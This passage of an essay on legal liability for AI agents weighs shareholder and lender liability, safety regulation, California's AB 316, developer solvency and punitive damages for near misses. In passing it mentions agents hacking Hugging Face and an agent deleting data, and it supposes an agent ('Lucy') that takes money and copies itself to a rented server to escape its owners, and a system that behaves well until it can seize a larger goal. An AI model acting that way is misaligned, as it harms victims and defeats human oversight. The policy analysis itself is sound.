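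It can also direct a court's attention to the wrong decision. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made up the answer, a court could compare the model to a careless professional. If the answer came from a database that the developer had connected to the model, the court would have to ask whether the model was careless to rely on the database, even though the developer chose the database.

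A legislature could close the first gap by making deployers liable for everything an agent does with the access they gave it. The A-corp proposal already treats any action taken with the company's digital key as the company's own. If the person who supplied the key also had to pay, the rule would cover the agent's unrelated fraud. Holding the developer of a downloadable model liable would still require a separate rule, based on the developer's own carelessness or on a defect in the model.

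### Collecting from sister companies, shareholders and lenders

Owners can defeat a rule that applies to each company separately by splitting their agents among many companies. Zucca would therefore add up liability across all entities under common control. The firm that took no care after dividing $20 million among twenty companies would then spend the full $230,000 on care. Adding up liability has less effect on an owner who put only $2 million into the whole group, since victims still could not reach the owner's other assets.

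Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters even if AI managers run the companies. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are each satisfied if either gets what she wants. If the law punishes only Anna, she may willingly take the blame while Betty keeps the benefits, so both must face the penalty. Ten A-corps pursuing one goal would be in much the same position. But they do not expect owners to create a company for every copy of an agent, because registration and capital cost money and many companies are awkward to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

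Carlton's taxi business gained from being split into ten companies, while AT&T has a lot to gain from its name and size. The main difficulty with adding up liability across companies is deciding what counts as control. An owner can put companies in relatives' names, or stay out of daily management to avoid looking like the person in charge. *Bestfoods* already gave parent companies a reason to stay out of daily management. A test based on who receives the profits would be harder to avoid than one based on who gives the instructions.

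In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that when a company cannot fully pay accident victims, its shareholders should pay the rest in proportion to their stakes. If $8 million remained unpaid, someone with 1 percent of the shares would owe $80,000, and a sole owner would owe the full amount. Investors would not need to worry about how rich the other investors were, because nobody would have to cover another shareholder's portion.

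Critics replied that collecting small amounts from thousands of people would be expensive, and that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people who have few assets or live abroad. Owners might also sell when they saw a lawsuit coming, so the law would have to fix a date to decide who owed the money. These problems are serious for a large listed company but matter less for a Delaware AIC, which has only one member. That member could itself be a company with almost no money, however. The double liability of bank owners suggests that such a rule can affect risk-taking even when it doesn't bring in every dollar owed.

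Making lenders pay can have the opposite effect, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995. Suppose a company that runs an agent borrows $1 million and will be worth $3 million at the end of the year, before repaying the loan. If the lender has first claim on the company's assets, it asks for only its $1 million back, so the owner has $2 million to lose.

If the law makes the lender pay whatever victims cannot collect, a lender that cannot observe care would ask for about $1.63 million back, acting like an insurer that charges a flat premium. As in the earlier insurance example, the owner then has only $1.37 million left to lose, and the chance of an accident rises from 5 percent to 7.3 percent.

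Victims recover in full if the lender is fully liable, and a lender that could inspect the agent might insist on better safeguards. But Pitchford found that when the lender cannot observe care, making it partly liable can prevent more accidents than making it fully liable. This is a good reason not to assume that full liability suits any defendant with money. Developers are better candidates for it because they choose how much care to take.

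### Safety rules that work without a solvent defendant

Safety regulation can require precautions before anyone is hurt, so it does not depend on a firm's ability to pay for accidents. In 1984 Shavell identified two reasons to favor regulation over liability: firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and they may escape a lawsuit. Liability does better when firms know more about their risks than officials do. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts need to act only after an accident.

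AI agents fit both of the conditions that favor regulation, but developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Suppose a regulator can verify only $100,000 worth of testing and requires every developer to do that much. Regulation is then most useful where liability is weakest. The requirement lowers the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 3.7 percent with a pool of $1 million or less, and from 5 percent to 3.7 percent with a $2 million pool. It adds nothing if the developer already bears half of the unpaid loss, because the developer then spends $179,000 anyway.

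A fine does not work on a company with no money, so regulators would need the power to stop an agent from operating or to regulate the developer that supplies its model.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. It can also reward precautions that no official has thought of. Weil was disagreeing with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had written that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation of advanced AI arrived.

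Ramakrishnan has since pointed out that relying on lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new dangers or publishing what they find, because victims may later use that evidence against them. This is particularly harmful in AI because everyone else depends on developers to discover many of the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing these risks.

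The two positions can be combined. Officials could require developers to run certain tests and report the results, and liability would give developers a reason to act on what the tests showed. Without the reporting requirement, stronger residual liability could make developers more careful about known dangers but less willing to look for new ones.

### The case for limiting owners' liability

Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability for the human owners of A-corps partly because owners need protection from their own agents. People will want agents to buy and sell things for them, but few will want to give an agent unlimited access to their bank accounts. A separate company with $5,000 in it lets the agent trade while limiting what it can lose. Limited liability also gives owners a reason to register, so that victims can find them.

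Registration could have a large benefit if victims could otherwise trace few accidents to an agent's owner. If they could trace only a tenth of the $10 million accidents, owners would expect to pay $1 million per accident, and a registered company with liability capped at $2 million would be safer. If they could trace half, owners would expect to pay $5 million per accident, and unlimited liability would produce much more care than the cap.

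This argument works best while registration is voluntary, since owners who had to register would need no reward for doing so. Compulsory registration would still be easy to evade, so a reward might help a little. But governments could offer a different reward, such as access to banks or public websites.

Arbel and colleagues also object that making owners pay for accidents they could not have prevented is unfair and deters nothing. Liability would not improve these owners' supervision, but it could affect whether they use an agent, how many they run and whose model they choose. An owner who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for a safer model, which gives developers a reason to build one. Insurance could spare owners the largest bills without removing that incentive, if premiums reflected the risk.

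Opponents of AI personhood focus on what the victim receives. In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use artificial legal persons to escape responsibility, leaving victims to sue a defendant with no assets. In a 2019 article, *Robot, Inc.*, the law professor Gerhard Wagner argued that because a robot has no money of its own, somebody else must supply its capital or insurance. If the manufacturer or user pays enough to cover the harm, the law could have made them liable directly, and if nobody does, the victim bears the loss.

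Wagner's argument seems right for an agent with a known and solvent owner. Giving the agent legal status may still be useful for keeping records, making contracts and identifying the owner, but none of these uses requires protecting the owner from liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes corporations and similar legal persons as devices the law creates to arrange liability among people. A legislature can therefore give an agent's company a name and a bank account while leaving its owner fully liable.

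Courts can also deal with some ownerless agents without making them legal persons. Alexander and colleagues cite an 1828 case that the United States brought against 422 casks of wine. Naming the casks as the defendant let the court decide who was entitled to them even if their owner was absent or unknown, and it didn't imply that the wine was responsible for anything. A court might seize an agent's funds in the same way, as it can already arrest a ship, without giving anyone a liability shield. That would help the victim only if the agent had money and the court could reach it.

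### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred an argument much like Air Canada's. Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

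The law bars a defense that had not yet worked. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant using it successfully, though Air Canada had tried. Victims must still prove every part of their case, including, in a negligence claim, that the defendant was careless. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make cases easier to prove.

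Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would interpret the ban so broadly that a company might be unable to introduce evidence about an AI system even when it was relevant to what caused the harm. The California Legislature clarified the bill in September 2025, and the final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a case like PocketOS, Anthropic could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that Railway should have required confirmation.

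AB 316 probably has little effect on a liability shield. The member of a Delaware AIC would not need to blame the AI, because it could argue that the debt belongs to the AIC, which is a separate company. Courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide whether its owners are liable for its debts. A Californian might therefore win a case against an AIC and still collect only what was in its pool. Section 1714.46 also sets no minimum for capital or insurance.

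California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, also describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. The bill would hold companies liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems.

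Lopez is more concerned about agents that no longer belong to anyone. A hypothetical agent named Lucy moves money into a wallet that only it controls, then copies itself to a rented server. Lopez knows of no documented case, but sees no technical obstacle to one. Residual liability could let Lucy's victims sue the developer if investigators could identify the model and who developed it. The rule would be harder to justify if the developer had released the model with safeguards and someone else had removed them. Ramakrishnan doubts that the developer should pay in that case, because the cost could make it impossible to release open models.

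### Whether developers could pay for a catastrophe

Residual liability lets victims collect up to the limit of the developer's own wealth, instead of only what is in the agent's pool. The leading developers could easily pay for a $10 million accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a bill of $20 billion, which Trout takes to be about the most that any one company can insure commercially. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants, cover losses in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies.

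In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt any of them. The start-ups were in a weaker position. Anthropic had about $2 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of around $60 billion. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost $5 billion, although investors valued it at $300 billion a few months later.

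A company with a high valuation may still lack the money to pay victims. Much of a start-up's value lies in its software and its staff, and the staff can leave, especially in California, where agreements not to work for a competitor are void. OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to raise $20 billion after a disaster, but the disaster could frighten investors away. Trout's figures are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, which could give it much more money to pay claims.

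The size of the harm matters more than the developer's exact finances. A developer worth $20 billion could pay for the $10 billion shared defect in the previous section, so residual liability would give it the full incentive to prevent one. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the same developer could lose no more than 2 percent of that amount. Joint liability would make other companies share the bill, but in a discussion included in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, Weil estimates that it would raise the largest payable amount by less than a factor of ten.

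Trout had expected a shortage of assets to be the main reason that leading developers take too little care, but he concluded otherwise. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His reasons are that they believe they are in a race of enormous importance, and that a start-up is more afraid of falling behind than of a rare lawsuit. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, he cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

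The thought experiment relies on intuition, and holding cash in reserve is different from expecting to lose it. But the wider argument gives some reason to think that care may respond less to liability than the table at the start of this section implies. It doesn't justify letting a developer put its agents in companies with $200,000 each, because competitive pressure makes every other incentive to be careful more valuable.

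Insurance could help the start-ups pay, but how careful they were would depend partly on whether the developer or the insurer paid first. Trout reports that Weil wants insurance to begin only after the developer has used up its own assets, which keeps the developer's money at risk. A policy that began after a small deductible would put much less of that money at risk. But it could also keep a company out of financial trouble, and Trout notes that fear of failure can itself make companies neglect rare dangers.

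Only governments could cover much more than $20 billion. A free government guarantee would make the incentive problem worse, because developers would expect taxpayers to pay for the largest disasters. Trout suggests that the state could instead charge developers risk-based premiums for this cover. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and a developer that halved the risk would save $500 million a year. The premium would work like a tax on risk, and the state could spend the money on safety. To set it, the state would have to estimate a probability that nobody has measured.

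### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. A developer whose system caused a smaller accident would owe punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, if the accident showed that the system might also have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

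Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a fault that has a 0.01 percent annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only $2 million, because it cannot pay more than it owns. The same fault also has a 2 percent annual chance of causing a contained accident that costs $10 million. Punitive damages of $4.9 billion after each contained accident would add the missing $98 million to the developer's expected annual cost. If a precaution reduced both risks by the same proportion, the developer would then have the right incentive to take it.

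The calculation works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one in a given year were 0.2 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $49 billion, which this developer could not pay. The developer's $20 billion is enough only if near misses are at least 49 times as likely as the catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that his framework would not work very well if developers expected few warnings.

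Developers might also remove the warnings without removing the danger. A power-seeking AI system could do something similar on its own. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to achieve a more ambitious goal. Weil would address the first problem by basing the extra damages on how much the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer would owe little extra for an accident unrelated to the larger danger. Courts would need experts to judge this, and their estimates might differ by large factors.

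American law would have to change considerably. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no precedent supports basing them on harm that never happened. Courts could change these rules, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example is 490 times. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would leave the developer's incentive unchanged.

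For dangers that may give no warning, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced system, with more cover for more capable systems. A developer that could not get an affordable policy would have to stop. The decision to proceed would then also depend on an insurer, which may be more cautious than the developer's managers. But if commercial cover is limited to about $20 billion, the insurer would also bear only 2 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.
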